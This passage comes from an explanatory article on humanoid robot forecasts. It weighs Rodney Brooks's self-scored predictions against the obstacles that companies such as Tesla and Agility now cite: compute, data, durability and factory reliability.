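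Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them every year. He predicts that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. He also predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, which is close to the Big Think article's view that even a dog-like robot may be decades away. Nothing on the market in 2026 contradicts either of his predictions. He has a good record on self-driving cars, where he expected slower progress than many companies promised.

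However, "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than promises. Most new technologies fail to arrive in any given year, so someone who always says "not yet" will usually be right until the technology arrives. Brooks also judges his own predictions. His record is a good reason to distrust dates one or two years away, but it gives much less support to claims about the next several decades.

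### What forecasters now consider the main obstacles

Moravec and Kurzweil treated computing power as the best guide to when robots would arrive, and some current forecasters still want more of it. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of the current one, into Optimus in 2027. Yao wants larger models, which take more computing power to train and run. Tesla and Yao both describe the added computing power as something the industry can buy or build within a few years, but neither expects it to be enough without more data.

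None of these forecasters says that progress depends on a better understanding of the brain. Brooks comes closest, arguing that engineers need to learn how human touch works. LeCun wants a different kind of AI model, Gajewski wants reliable movements, and Lee lists several needs, including progress on handling objects, generalization, long tasks, safety and cost.

The companies that sell robots have increasingly practical worries. Musk wants parts that won't wear out quickly. The conditions on Agility's big order include working speed, uninterrupted running time and accuracy in placing objects. Yao admits it is "genuinely difficult" to make a humanoid that runs stably in a factory. He says industrial customers judge a robot by its success rate, cycle time, stability and cost, and don't care what technology is inside.
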